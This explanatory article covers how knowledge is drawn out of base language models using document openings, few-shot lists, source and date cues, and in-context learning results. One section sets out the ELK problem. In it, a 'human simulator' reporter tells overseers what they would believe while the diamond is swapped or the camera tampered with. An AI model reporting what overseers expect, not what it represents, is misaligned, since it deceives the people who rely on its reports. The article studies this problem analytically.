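# Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Base Language Models with Few-Shot Prompts and Text Continuation

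## Base models, completions and latent knowledge

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants run on instruction-tuned models, which began as base models and were then trained further to answer requests. A base model only takes some text, the prompt, and continues it with more text, the completion. To find out what a base model has learned about a subject, people therefore write the opening of a document, or the first few entries of a list, and read how the model continues it.

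Researchers use "elicitation" to mean any procedure intended to reveal a model's knowledge or abilities. Elicitation by completion takes few resources and leaves the model unchanged, but its errors are easy to miss because a false completion can be as fluent as a true one. Most measurements in this field concern short facts (a birth year, a capital, the area of a lake) and true-or-false judgements, so the claim that a model "knows" something usually refers only to these.

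### How a base model produces an answer

The model works one token at a time. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different completion each time. The loop runs until the program reaches a length limit or a stopping mark, and no step checks the finished sentence for accuracy.

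Because each prediction takes in all the earlier tokens, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write this, for a text **w** made up of N tokens, as

$$p(\mathbf{w}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \ldots, w_1).$$

An answer is only the last stretch of such a text. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, use the same product for an answer *y* of *n* tokens that follows a prompt σ:

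$$P(y \mid \sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(y^{(i)} \mid \sigma, y^{(1)}, \ldots, y^{(i-1)}\big).$$

Suppose the prompt is "Einstein was born in the year" and the model's vocabulary splits 1879 into three tokens, "18", "7" and "9". (The numbers are invented.) The model gives "18" a probability of 0.9, "7" a probability of 0.8 after "18", and "9" a probability of 0.95 after "18" and "7". The probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The wrong answer 1878 differs only in the last token, and if the model gives "8" a probability of 0.02 there, the probability of 1878 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0144.

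No factor in the product can exceed 1, so "Princeton, New Jersey" can never score higher than "Princeton", though both may be correct. Petroni and colleagues avoided the complications of longer answers by testing only single-token answers. Wu and colleagues instead use a multiple-choice test with 100 options, comparing the correct answer's product with those of the other answers, so only the ranking matters.

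A base model may not follow a plain question with its answer, because it predicts how a document would continue. Questions like "Who developed the theory of relativity?" appear in quizzes, exam papers and homework sheets, where the next line is often another question. A model that continues with "Who discovered penicillin?" has therefore predicted the document well. Petroni and colleagues reworded the question as "The theory of relativity was developed by", and nearly every sensible continuation of that begins with a name.

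QSTN's *Guide*, the documentation for a software package that gives questionnaires to language models, includes a real run of this kind on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model. The prompt asked how one would most enjoy spending a quiet afternoon and listed four lettered options. The model continued with "Each option is answered by a percentage", as if the text were describing the survey. When "Answer: (" was added to the end of the prompt, the model completed it with "A". The run used only one question, about taste, so it illustrates the mechanism but provides no evidence about stored facts.

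### Facts as triples

Researchers usually measure a model's knowledge by counting facts, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Einstein, birth year, 1879). The experimenter gives the model the subject and relation, in any wording or layout, and checks whether it produces the object. In this setting, latent knowledge is information in the model's weights that a given prompt may or may not elicit.

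Definitions of "knowing" a triple differ in strictness. For Petroni and colleagues, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses it. Wu and colleagues use a multiple-choice test and require the model to give the correct object a higher probability than the alternatives. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact, meaning the model can reproduce it in a context like the training text, from recalling it under other wordings. All three definitions are about behaviour, and none requires a view on whether a language model believes anything.

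Triples suit facts with one short, settled answer. They are of little use for questions such as why a war began or whether a proof is sound, and results from triples may not carry over to them.

### Likely text and true text

Eliciting knowledge from a base model is difficult because the model predicts likely text, which need not be true. For Einstein's birth year, the likely answer and the true one mostly coincide, because most documents that mention the year get it right. They differ for popular misconceptions, in fiction, and in documents that already contain mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that developers typically train language models to imitate text whether or not it is correct, so false text in the prompt should make further false text more likely. *Article review*, a LessWrong forum commentary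 on their work, gives the extreme example of a model that states in Danish that it speaks no Danish. A base model will produce this denial if it is the more probable completion.

Although a false completion does not prove that a model lacks the information, a correct one may be just a decent guess. When Petroni and colleagues had the model BERT complete "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", it gave Rome and Florence, the correct answer, the same log probability to one decimal place, with Naples just behind. An Italian city was a safe prediction for a man with that name, and the test would have counted the fact as known if Florence had scored slightly higher.

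*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its general form and its name, often shortened to ELK. In its example, an AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. The system uses a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage looks good to them. But some actions could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The predictor must somehow represent the swap or tampering to predict that footage correctly, so it contains information that the people watching have no access to.

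The obvious remedy is to train a second output, the "reporter", which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training questions come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- The "direct translator" takes what the predictor represents about the situation and puts it into human terms.
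- The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the simple cases, so training on those cases favors neither. They differ only where a person would be fooled, which is where the diamond's owner needs the truth. If the people labeling the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

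Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so a plausible counterexample was enough for them to reject this one. They did not show that real training yields human simulators, and they thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter would naturally learn honest translation. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that later evidence makes the gap between what models represent and what they output an empirical matter, because models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and their internal activations carry signals about whether a statement is true even when their output is misleading. This evidence supports the existence of the gap, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training would produce an honest translator or a human simulator.

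A base model is close to the human simulator by construction, because it is trained to predict text that people wrote. Prompting does not change that, but a good prompt can set up a document in which what a person would write next is also true, such as a reference work or a list whose earlier entries are all correct. The comparison with the SmartVault is limited, because an experimenter who tests a model on facts like Einstein's birth year can look up the answers, which the owner of the diamond cannot do.

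### From blanks to demonstrations

The practice of reading facts out of a language model's predictions took shape in 2019 with LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank tests published by Petroni and colleagues. They turned subject-relation-object triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranked a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens by how probable each was in the gap. On the largest part of the test, which covered about 34,000 facts across 41 relations, the best model, the larger version of BERT, ranked the right object first 32.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common object for each relation would have scored 22%. On one-to-one relations, such as capitals, the model scored 74.5%.

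Petroni and colleagues had written one prompt per relation by hand. They acknowledged that other wordings did better or worse, so their scores were a lower bound on the models' knowledge. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to raise that bound with better prompts. They mined Wikipedia for phrases that link subjects to objects, and paraphrased prompts by translating them into another language and back. Without any change to the weights of the smaller BERT, the best single prompt per relation raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several prompts raised it to 39.6%.

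Such scores are an imperfect lower bound on what a model knows, because they count some correct answers that don't reflect knowledge. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this early work, reports that BERT could guess some answers from surface cues, and that its accuracy fell steeply when testers added a negation or an irrelevant statement.

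BERT also differs from a base model in today's sense because it uses the words on both sides of the gap. A left-to-right model can use only the words before the gap, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate recall in such models. The natural fix is to put the gap at the end, so that the model continues an unfinished text.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's left-to-right model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers put demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task, before the item they wanted answered. The model adapted to the task with no change to its weights, an ability they called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no demonstrations (zero-shot), 68.0% with one, and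 71.2% with as many as would fit (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. The demonstrations added about seven points, so GPT-3 reached most of its few-shot score on this test without any examples. Later writers often use "few-shot" only for a handful of demonstrations and "many-shot" for dozens or more.

### Who uses the technique now

Researchers can use few-shot prompts and text continuation to compare what different models know. A prompt tuned to one model may put another at a disadvantage, whereas a plain list of examples works on any model. Wu and colleagues used such lists to compare 49 open models on 20,000 facts. Calderon and colleagues tested in two ways whether 13 models had stored a fact. They cut Wikipedia passages off just before a key name or date and had the models complete them. They also put a direct question after the same passage, because models with further training do not reliably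 continue a document.

Developers and researchers also need to evaluate models before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. At that point they have only completions to work with. These evaluations can decide which version of a model they use. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe a probe that puts about 100 facts with known answers in several wordings each, samples 8 to 12 answers, and counts how often the most frequent answer is right. It takes roughly an hour on one graphics processor per model version. They used the probe to choose a base model over its instruction-tuned counterpart, which produced fewer correct facts.

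Their purpose was to build a collection of facts, probably the most practical use of the three. *REAP* (2026) also builds a knowledge base from a model without outside sources. Khalil and Mourad entered the 2026 edition of LM-KBC, a shared task in which a system receives a subject and a relation and must list every correct object, or nothing if none exists. The rules forbid retrieval and fine-tuning. Khalil and Mourad have the model continue text instead of asking it questions. For lake areas, their prompt gives a few finished sentences like "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres." and then breaks off after "The total area of Vygozero is".

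The system scored 0.684 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing entries, against 0.296 for the organisers' baseline. Part of that gap arises because the system can abstain when the evidence for any answer is too weak. The baseline always answers, so it scores zero on the nearly 20% of items that have no correct answer. The system's scores also varied widely by topic, from 0.958 on which countries share a land border to 0.316 on the seating capacity of venues. Someone using it to fill a database could accept the borders with little checking but would need to verify every seating capacity.

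## Opening a document for the model to continue

Khalil and Mourad's lake prompt stops just before the number, so a number is the most likely continuation. An experimenter can do the same with encyclopedia entries, quiz sheets, obituaries and programming manuals. These all have places where a particular kind of fact has to appear, and a base model's training text contains many such documents.

### Writing the opening

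Suppose someone wants to know what year a bridge opened. They first choose a kind of document that would state the year early on, such as an encyclopedia entry. A travel blog might mention it only after several paragraphs, or not at all. They then write the start of the entry and stop just before the year, for instance after "The bridge opened to traffic in". If they stopped after "The bridge", the model could just as well continue with the bridge's length or designer.

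The model continues the text, and the surrounding program cuts the completion at a stopping mark, a character or short string that the experimenter chose beforehand. Without one, the model would write the rest of the entry and perhaps start another. A line break works well when each fact has its own line. A full stop works for years but would cut "St. Louis" down to "St". If the opening puts the answer inside quotation marks, the closing quotation mark ends it cleanly.

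### A weighted mixture of documents

The opening changes the answer because it changes what sort of document the text is likely to be. Let *k* stand for a kind of document, such as an encyclopedia entry or a forum thread. The probability of the next token *w* after a prompt *x* is then

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(w \mid k, x).$$

Each kind of document has its own prediction for the next token, and the first factor is the weight that this prediction gets. The weights follow Bayes' rule:

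$$p(k \mid x) \propto p(k)\, p(x \mid k).$$

A kind of document therefore gets a large weight if it is common in the training text and often contains text like the prompt.

The first equation is the law of total probability, so it holds exactly for the training text, however one sorts the documents into kinds. For a model, it is an approximation whose accuracy depends on how closely the model's predictions match the text. The approximation doesn't require the model to store a list of document types in its weights.

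In this example with invented numbers, the only documents are encyclopedias and posts on a chat forum where people answer from memory. In encyclopedias, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" with probability 0.97 and "Sydney" with probability 0.01. On the forum, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.55. With no header above the sentence, both kinds of document are equally likely. An encyclopedia-style header is 19 times as common in encyclopedias as on the forum, so adding one raises the probability that the document is an encyclopedia from 0.50 to 0.95. A forum-style header is 9 times as common on the forum as in encyclopedias, so adding one instead lowers that probability to 0.10.

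| Opening | Weight of encyclopedia | Weight of forum | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No header | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.280 |
| Encyclopedia header | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.942 | 0.037 |
| Forum header | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.457 | 0.496 |

For example, the probability of "Canberra" under the forum header is 0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.457. Greedy decoding gives "Canberra" in the first two rows and "Sydney" in the third. A tester who tried only the forum header would conclude that the model did not know the capital, even though only the weights on the two underlying predictions differ between rows.

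The weights also change as the completion grows. Under the encyclopedia header, the model would sample "Sydney" about 4% of the time. Most of that 4% comes from the forum, so sampling "Sydney" raises the forum's weight from 0.05 to 0.74, and the rest of the completion will probably read like a forum post.

A kind of document can be as narrow as the work of a single writer. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes how the base model of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue such a story well, a model has to predict what Linda believes, what David wants and what the story's implied author would write next. Anthropic points out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama similarly requires modeling Obama.

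### Making the answer the natural continuation

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that GPT-3's predictions cover the ways *any* person could continue a prompt, so the completions of an ambiguous prompt can look like the work of several different people. They therefore advise writing a prompt that both fits the continuation the experimenter wants and clashes with unwanted ones.

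One example prompt reads "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure was that the model wrote a second French sentence. Adding a line break after the first sentence or putting it in quotation marks makes a translation more likely, but the model may still continue in French, since French passages can run over several lines and contain quotations. A more reliable layout puts the label "French:" before the sentence and ends with "English:", after which almost any sensible continuation is a translation.

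Reynolds and McDonell tested several layouts on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 base models. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no demonstrations | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 demonstrations | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no demonstrations | 23.5 | 33.3 |
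| "Masterful French translator", no demonstrations | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the two labels alone did better than ten demonstrations in OpenAI's format. In many of the failures with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model continued in French or wrote a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in, instead of translating. The low score in the first row is therefore weak evidence of how much French the model had learned.

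The prompt in the last row described a masterful French translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". It scored three points higher than the plain labels on Babbage and slightly lower on Curie, so most of the improvement probably comes from making the task unmistakable rather than from selecting a competent writer. The evidence covers only one translation task, and OpenAI's published scores with 64 demonstrations (36.4 for the model that Reynolds and McDonell matched to Babbage, and 38.3 for the one they matched to Curie) are higher than any in the table.

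For tasks that are hard to describe, Reynolds and McDonell suggest setting the prompt in a familiar situation. If a prompt asks outright for patient explanations and honest corrections, the model may continue it as a comic dialogue in which one speaker is always wrong and the other grows exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities, and the continuation is more likely to keep them.

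Janus, a writer who spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, gives much the same advice. The best-known example is sorting a list of numbers. GPT-3 did this better when the prompt suggested the output of a Python program running the command list.sort() than when it just read "sort the following list", according to the *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, an introduction to Janus's collected posts. The likely continuation of the plain request may include a person's flawed attempt, whereas list.sort() in a tutorial is normally followed by the computer's correct output. In *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, Aivean (2021) wrote a similar prompt for Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code. The prompt opens like a tutorial, explaining that list.sort() puts the smallest integer first and the largest last.

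The sorting result may not hold for other models. A forum user who tried to reproduce it found that a base model sorted about 60% of ten-number lists correctly with or without the Python opening. On Mixtral 8x7B, another base model, no format was clearly better. The user suggested that models past a certain size may reach their best performance on such problems with any prompt format. Sorting also tests a procedure rather than recall of facts, so even a solid result would not show that a better opening brings out more stored facts.

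### Cues about source and date

If the mixture account is right, naming a reliable source in the prompt should bring out more reliable answers. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested a version of this idea. They added a phrase to factual questions telling the model to rely on Wikipedia, then measured how much of its reply appeared word for word in Wikipedia. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, cuts a reply *Y* into overlapping sequences of 25 characters and takes the share that occurs in a body of text *C*:

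$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y;C) = \frac{\text{sequences in } Y \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{all sequences in } Y}.$$

Most of the experiments used ChatGPT, an instruction-tuned model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the most effective phrase raised the share of text matching Wikipedia from 32.8% to 37.0% and accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%. On TriviaQA, the same phrase lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%. Telling the model to use Reddit instead cut the match with Wikipedia on Natural Questions to 26.5%. Naming a source clearly changed where the wording came from, but its effect on accuracy was small and not always positive.

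Text that closely matches Wikipedia tends to be more accurate. Weller and colleagues checked 50 replies by hand at each of four levels of overlap with Wikipedia, and found false content in 20% of those with the least overlap and 6% of those with the most. But a reply that closely matches Wikipedia can still be wrong. One question asked for the end of Smokey Bear's slogan, "Remember, only you can". With the Wikipedia phrase added to the prompt, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J answered "remember" and gave an explanation that overlapped more with Wikipedia than its reply without the phrase.

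For base models, the most relevant comparison is between two versions of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The phrase roughly doubled the amount of matching text from the instruction-tuned version, but made almost no difference for the version without instruction tuning, which researchers had adapted to continue text. This is only weak evidence against the mixture account, because the phrase was an instruction, and an instruction in a document isn't always followed by text that carries it out. An opening that looked like a Wikipedia page would have been a fairer test.

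Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, worked only with base models and controlled their training data. They trained two 1.6-billion-parameter models on the same 160 billion tokens of web text. One model received only the text. For the other, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, on a line above the text for the first 90% of training. They left the domain out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

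They then wrote a suitable web address for each of ten multiple-choice tests and put it at the top of the prompt, above five demonstrations. Some of the addresses were invented, like www.factquizmaster.com. Average scores rose only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary model and from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses.

The choice of address mattered more when Gao and colleagues removed the demonstrations. They tested the model trained with addresses using www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and boards.4chan.org, a message board with a reputation for offensive posts. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% with the trivia site, 53.6% with the message board and 54.7% with no address. On the three other tests, it scored 4.0 to 4.6 points higher with the trivia site than with the message board. With 1,000 questions per test and a single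 training run, a one-point difference could easily be chance, but a seven-point gap is hard to explain that way. Demonstrations may already provide most of the information an address would, which would explain why the address helped so little in the five-demonstration tests. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different addresses.

When Gao and colleagues had both models write freely, starting with en.wikipedia.org made even the ordinary model's text less toxic, though the reduction was larger for the model that had trained with addresses. Ordinary web text seems to mention Wikipedia often enough for the name to affect tone. But in these experiments, an address improved answers only for the model that had seen addresses attached to documents during training.

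A model can also come to depend on such labels. Gao and colleagues trained another model with an address on every document, without switching to plain text at the end of training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 28.8% when the prompt had no address, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model. An experimenter who didn't know how it was trained would have badly underestimated it.

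A date at the top of the prompt should work like a source, shifting the weights towards text from that year. A newspaper report from 1996 and one from 2016 name different presidents and give different populations for the same city. This shift is only a prediction of the mixture account, and its size will depend on how often dates appear next to the relevant facts in the training text. Experimenters can test for it on a given model with facts they can look up for each year, such as who held an office. Without a date, the prompt "The population of the city is" leaves the year open, and a completion that a grader marks as wrong may have been right ten years earlier.

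### Inferring the author

A base model can use the wording of a prompt to infer who wrote it, even if the prompt names nobody. Users of base models call this "truesight". In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, Janus describes a prompt for which the GPT-4 base model gave substantial probability only to people who comment on LessWrong, although the prompt did not mention the site.

Other users of the GPT-4 base model tell similar stories:

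- Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, tried it as a writing assistant. In a simulated conversation about a draft of his, the completions repeatedly insisted that Drexler was the author.
- A Haskell programmer started with two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds, the model produced a link to the repository that held her drafts, with her name in it.
- The blogger Gwern Branwen pasted in a new comment of his own, followed by a date and the word "Author:", and the model completed it with his name.

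In another case, a user formatted a personal text as a blog post and asked for several continuations. One was a second post listing ideas the author endorsed. It included several unusual beliefs that the user held but did not think the text had revealed. It also included beliefs the user did not hold, and it left out AI, the user's main interest at the time.

These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to pass on the successes. Drexler and Branwen have also published a great deal, so their names were likely guesses for texts on their usual subjects, whatever the style. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, attributed a post to the blogger Dynomight but kept adding extra i's to the name. Dynomight suspects the model learned this spelling in training from an old subscription form on the blog. Branwen reports that GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, could identify him too, so the ability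 is not limited to base models.

A controlled test would use new texts by many writers, including obscure ones, on subjects that don't give them away. It would compare how often the model names the right author with how often one could guess the author from the topic alone. Until someone runs such a test on a particular model, the anecdotes suggest only that base models can pick up on authorship, at least for some prolific writers, and don't show how often they get it right.

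Spelling, tone and vocabulary are part of the prompt, so they matter when eliciting facts. A carelessly typed opening may lead the model to give more weight to what careless writers would say, and an opening in the style of one online community may bring out what that community believes.

### Openings that give away or spoil the answer

A detailed opening can contain the answer. In the test by Petroni and colleagues, BERT gave Rome and Florence nearly equal probability as Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace. The opening "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, a Florentine composer, was born in" would very likely have made Florence the clear favorite, even if the model had stored nothing about Conti. The experimenter can check for this by replacing Conti's name with an invented one, because if the completion is still "Florence", the opening supplied the answer.

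An encyclopedia opening makes stored facts easiest to extract, but it carries a further risk for obscure subjects because it also makes made-up facts look most official. Nearly every encyclopedia gives a year after "The bridge opened to traffic in", so the model will produce one whether or not it has stored the right year.

The opening may also select a writer who would get the answer wrong. This is easy to see with the forum in the Canberra example, but it can also happen with openings meant to select an expert. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a story about a machine called the Expert Generator, which finds the person best qualified to answer a question, and left GPT-3 to fill in the name. When the question was what humankind should do to keep artificial general intelligence aligned with human interests, GPT-3 filled in "Elon Musk" and continued the story with a narrator who was surprised because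 he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. Musk is a plausible name in a story about AI, whether or not he is qualified to answer. In another run, the question was to calculate f(f(3)) for f(x) = x², which is 81. GPT-3 filled in the mathematician John von Neumann. The narrator asked him the question several times, and von Neumann "stared at me silently".

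## Giving a list of examples for the model to extend

A prompt written in prose can give away the answer or lead the model to imitate the wrong author. A list of examples is less likely to do either because it needs very few words. Given the prompt "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", a base model that continues the pattern will write 1879, Einstein's birth year. The experimenter doesn't have to mention births or decide what kind of document would report them.

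### Recognizing a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help a model in two ways. They can indicate which familiar task the experimenter means and what an answer looks like, or they can convey the rule that connects inputs with answers. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, use "task recognition" for picking out a familiar task and "task learning" for picking up a rule from the examples. They tell the two apart by asking whether the model uses the pairing of inputs with answers. Suppose the prompt contains *K* inputs, each with its label, and θ stands for the model's weights. If only task recognition is at work, the model predicts the same thing as it would from a heap of inputs and a separate heap of labels:

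$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}_{i=1}^K\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^K, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^K\big).$$

When a prompt lists film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", the reviews and label words alone are enough to suggest sorting by sentiment, a task the model has seen many times in training. The model can then label a new review sensibly even if the labels in the prompt are wrong. If the labels are 0 and 1 with arbitrary meanings, the model can tell which one stands for praise only from how the examples match reviews to labels.

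Lists of facts don't fit neatly under either term. Without their pairing, the names Feynman and Heisenberg and the years 1918 and 1901 suggest that the answer should be a year, but they don't show which kind, since Nobel prizes were also awarded in both years. Feynman won his prize in 1965 and Heisenberg won his in 1932, so the model needs the pairs to tell that the list gives birth years. But other physicists' birth years can't teach it Einstein's, which must come from its weights or from a guess. Lists are therefore suitable for measuring stored facts, because the examples supply only the relation and the format, and the model has to supply the answer.

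### Examples as evidence about a hidden concept

A base model can extend an experimenter's list of examples even though it never trained on that task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose a reason for this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, based on the fact that the sentences in a document are related. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer early on what sort of text it has been given. Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for the hidden property that a document's sentences share.

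In their example, the prompt has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On their account, the model infers the concept behind the lines and predicts accordingly:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

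This is the same weighted mixture as before, but over concepts instead of kinds of document. It uses an integral instead of a sum because concepts may vary continuously.

More examples help because their evidence multiplies. Let θ now stand for a concept rather than for the model's weights, and let θ* be the concept that the experimenter means. After a list *S*ₙ of *n* examples and an unfinished last item, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to θ* has changed by the factor

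$$\exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x_{\text{test}} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

The quantity *r*ₙ measures how much better or worse the rival explains the prompt, averaged over the examples. If *r*ₙ converges to a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as the list grows.

Xie and colleagues faced the difficulty that a list isn't a natural document. In a biography, "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so every jump to a new example is improbable text under any concept. They proved that the model still infers the right concept if each example carries more information about it than the jump obscures. They also trained small models on artificial documents with hidden concepts. These models learned from examples in the prompt and did better with more and longer examples. This ability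 depended on the concept structure in the training data.

Their proof assumes that the model has fitted its training data perfectly and that the data contains the intended concept. So it explains how a list could pick out a relation in that data, such as birth years, but not how a model could learn a new one. Several other Bayesian accounts followed, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023).

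There is also evidence against the strict version of the Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner's prediction for a given item should stay the same on average when someone extends the list with examples drawn from the learner's own predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work in which language models violated this requirement, known as the martingale property. The Bayesian account is probably best treated as an approximation that explains why extra examples narrow down the relation, even if the model doesn't carry out the calculation.

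### What happens when the labels are wrong

If demonstrations only help a model recognize a task, wrong labels should do little damage. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) seemed to confirm this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six models, almost all of them base models, 16 demonstrations from each of 26 datasets and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They scored each model both by the probability of a label given the input ("direct") and by the probability of the input given a label ("channel"). Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels still worked much better than no demonstrations.

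Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, it fell by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring. Showing only inputs or only labels was about as bad as showing no demonstrations, and sometimes worse. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show what the inputs are like, which answers are possible and how inputs and answers are formatted as pairs. They did not test tasks in which the model writes its own answer, which is how people usually elicit facts.

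The result did not hold up as a general rule. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that averaging over datasets had hidden large differences between them. Its researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy *y* against the percentage *s* of correct labels:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

Over 17 classification datasets, the slope averaged about 0.31 in their set-up, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. It was steepest on a set of hate-speech examples, where the base model GPT-J scored up to 80 points higher with all correct labels than with all incorrect ones.

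Entirely incorrect labels are a harsher test than random labels because, in a task with two possible answers, they consistently reverse the rule, while random labels are still right about half the time. A model that learns from the pairs will apply the reversed rule and get nearly everything wrong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also reports that the models struggled to beat chance on the datasets with the flattest slopes. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much on those datasets, so some of the apparent robustness was due to poor performance.

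Pan and colleagues explained much of the disagreement by varying model size and the number of demonstrations. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets, with three kinds of label.

| Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can draw on | Effect of larger models and more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Best results throughout |
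| Random | Recognition only | Little change |
| Arbitrary numbers, used consistently within a prompt | Learning only | Steep improvement |

With random labels and eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above chance. When arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels. But the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct labels when given only 16 examples. Min and colleagues had mostly used models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 demonstrations, a range in which random labels lower scores only slightly.

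Later evidence is mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models can learn new tasks from a prompt but never fully overcome associations from their training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a few wrong entries in a list are harmless. These experiments mostly used tasks with a handful of possible labels, so they are weak evidence about a list of birth years.

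### A bare list of subjects and objects

Wu and colleagues used lists in their knowledge test because they distrusted prompts that state the relation in words. Such prompts test whether the model can interpret the wording as well as whether it has learned the fact, and the wording can also hint at the answer. For the relation "position held", Jiang and colleagues had found that "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y". But "elected" rules out jobs like professor and favors ones like president, so some of the improvement may have come from the hint.

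Wu and colleagues therefore left the relation unnamed. For a relation *r*, they take *n* known facts, write each subject followed by its object, and end with the subject they want to test:

$$\sigma(x, r) = x_1\, y_1\, x_2\, y_2 \ldots x_n\, y_n\, x.$$

Only spaces separate the items. A prompt for birth dates begins "Albert Einstein 14 March 1879 Ernest Rutherford 30 August 1871" and, after many more pairs, ends with "Max Planck". The format is the same for every relation and every model, so an experimenter has little room to reword the prompt until the score looks good.

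They score the model in two ways. In free generation, it writes its own continuation, and they check whether it has given the right object. The other score comes from their multiple-choice test with 100 candidates. If *y*\* is the right object and 𝒴 is the set of 99 wrong ones, the model's choice is the most probable candidate,

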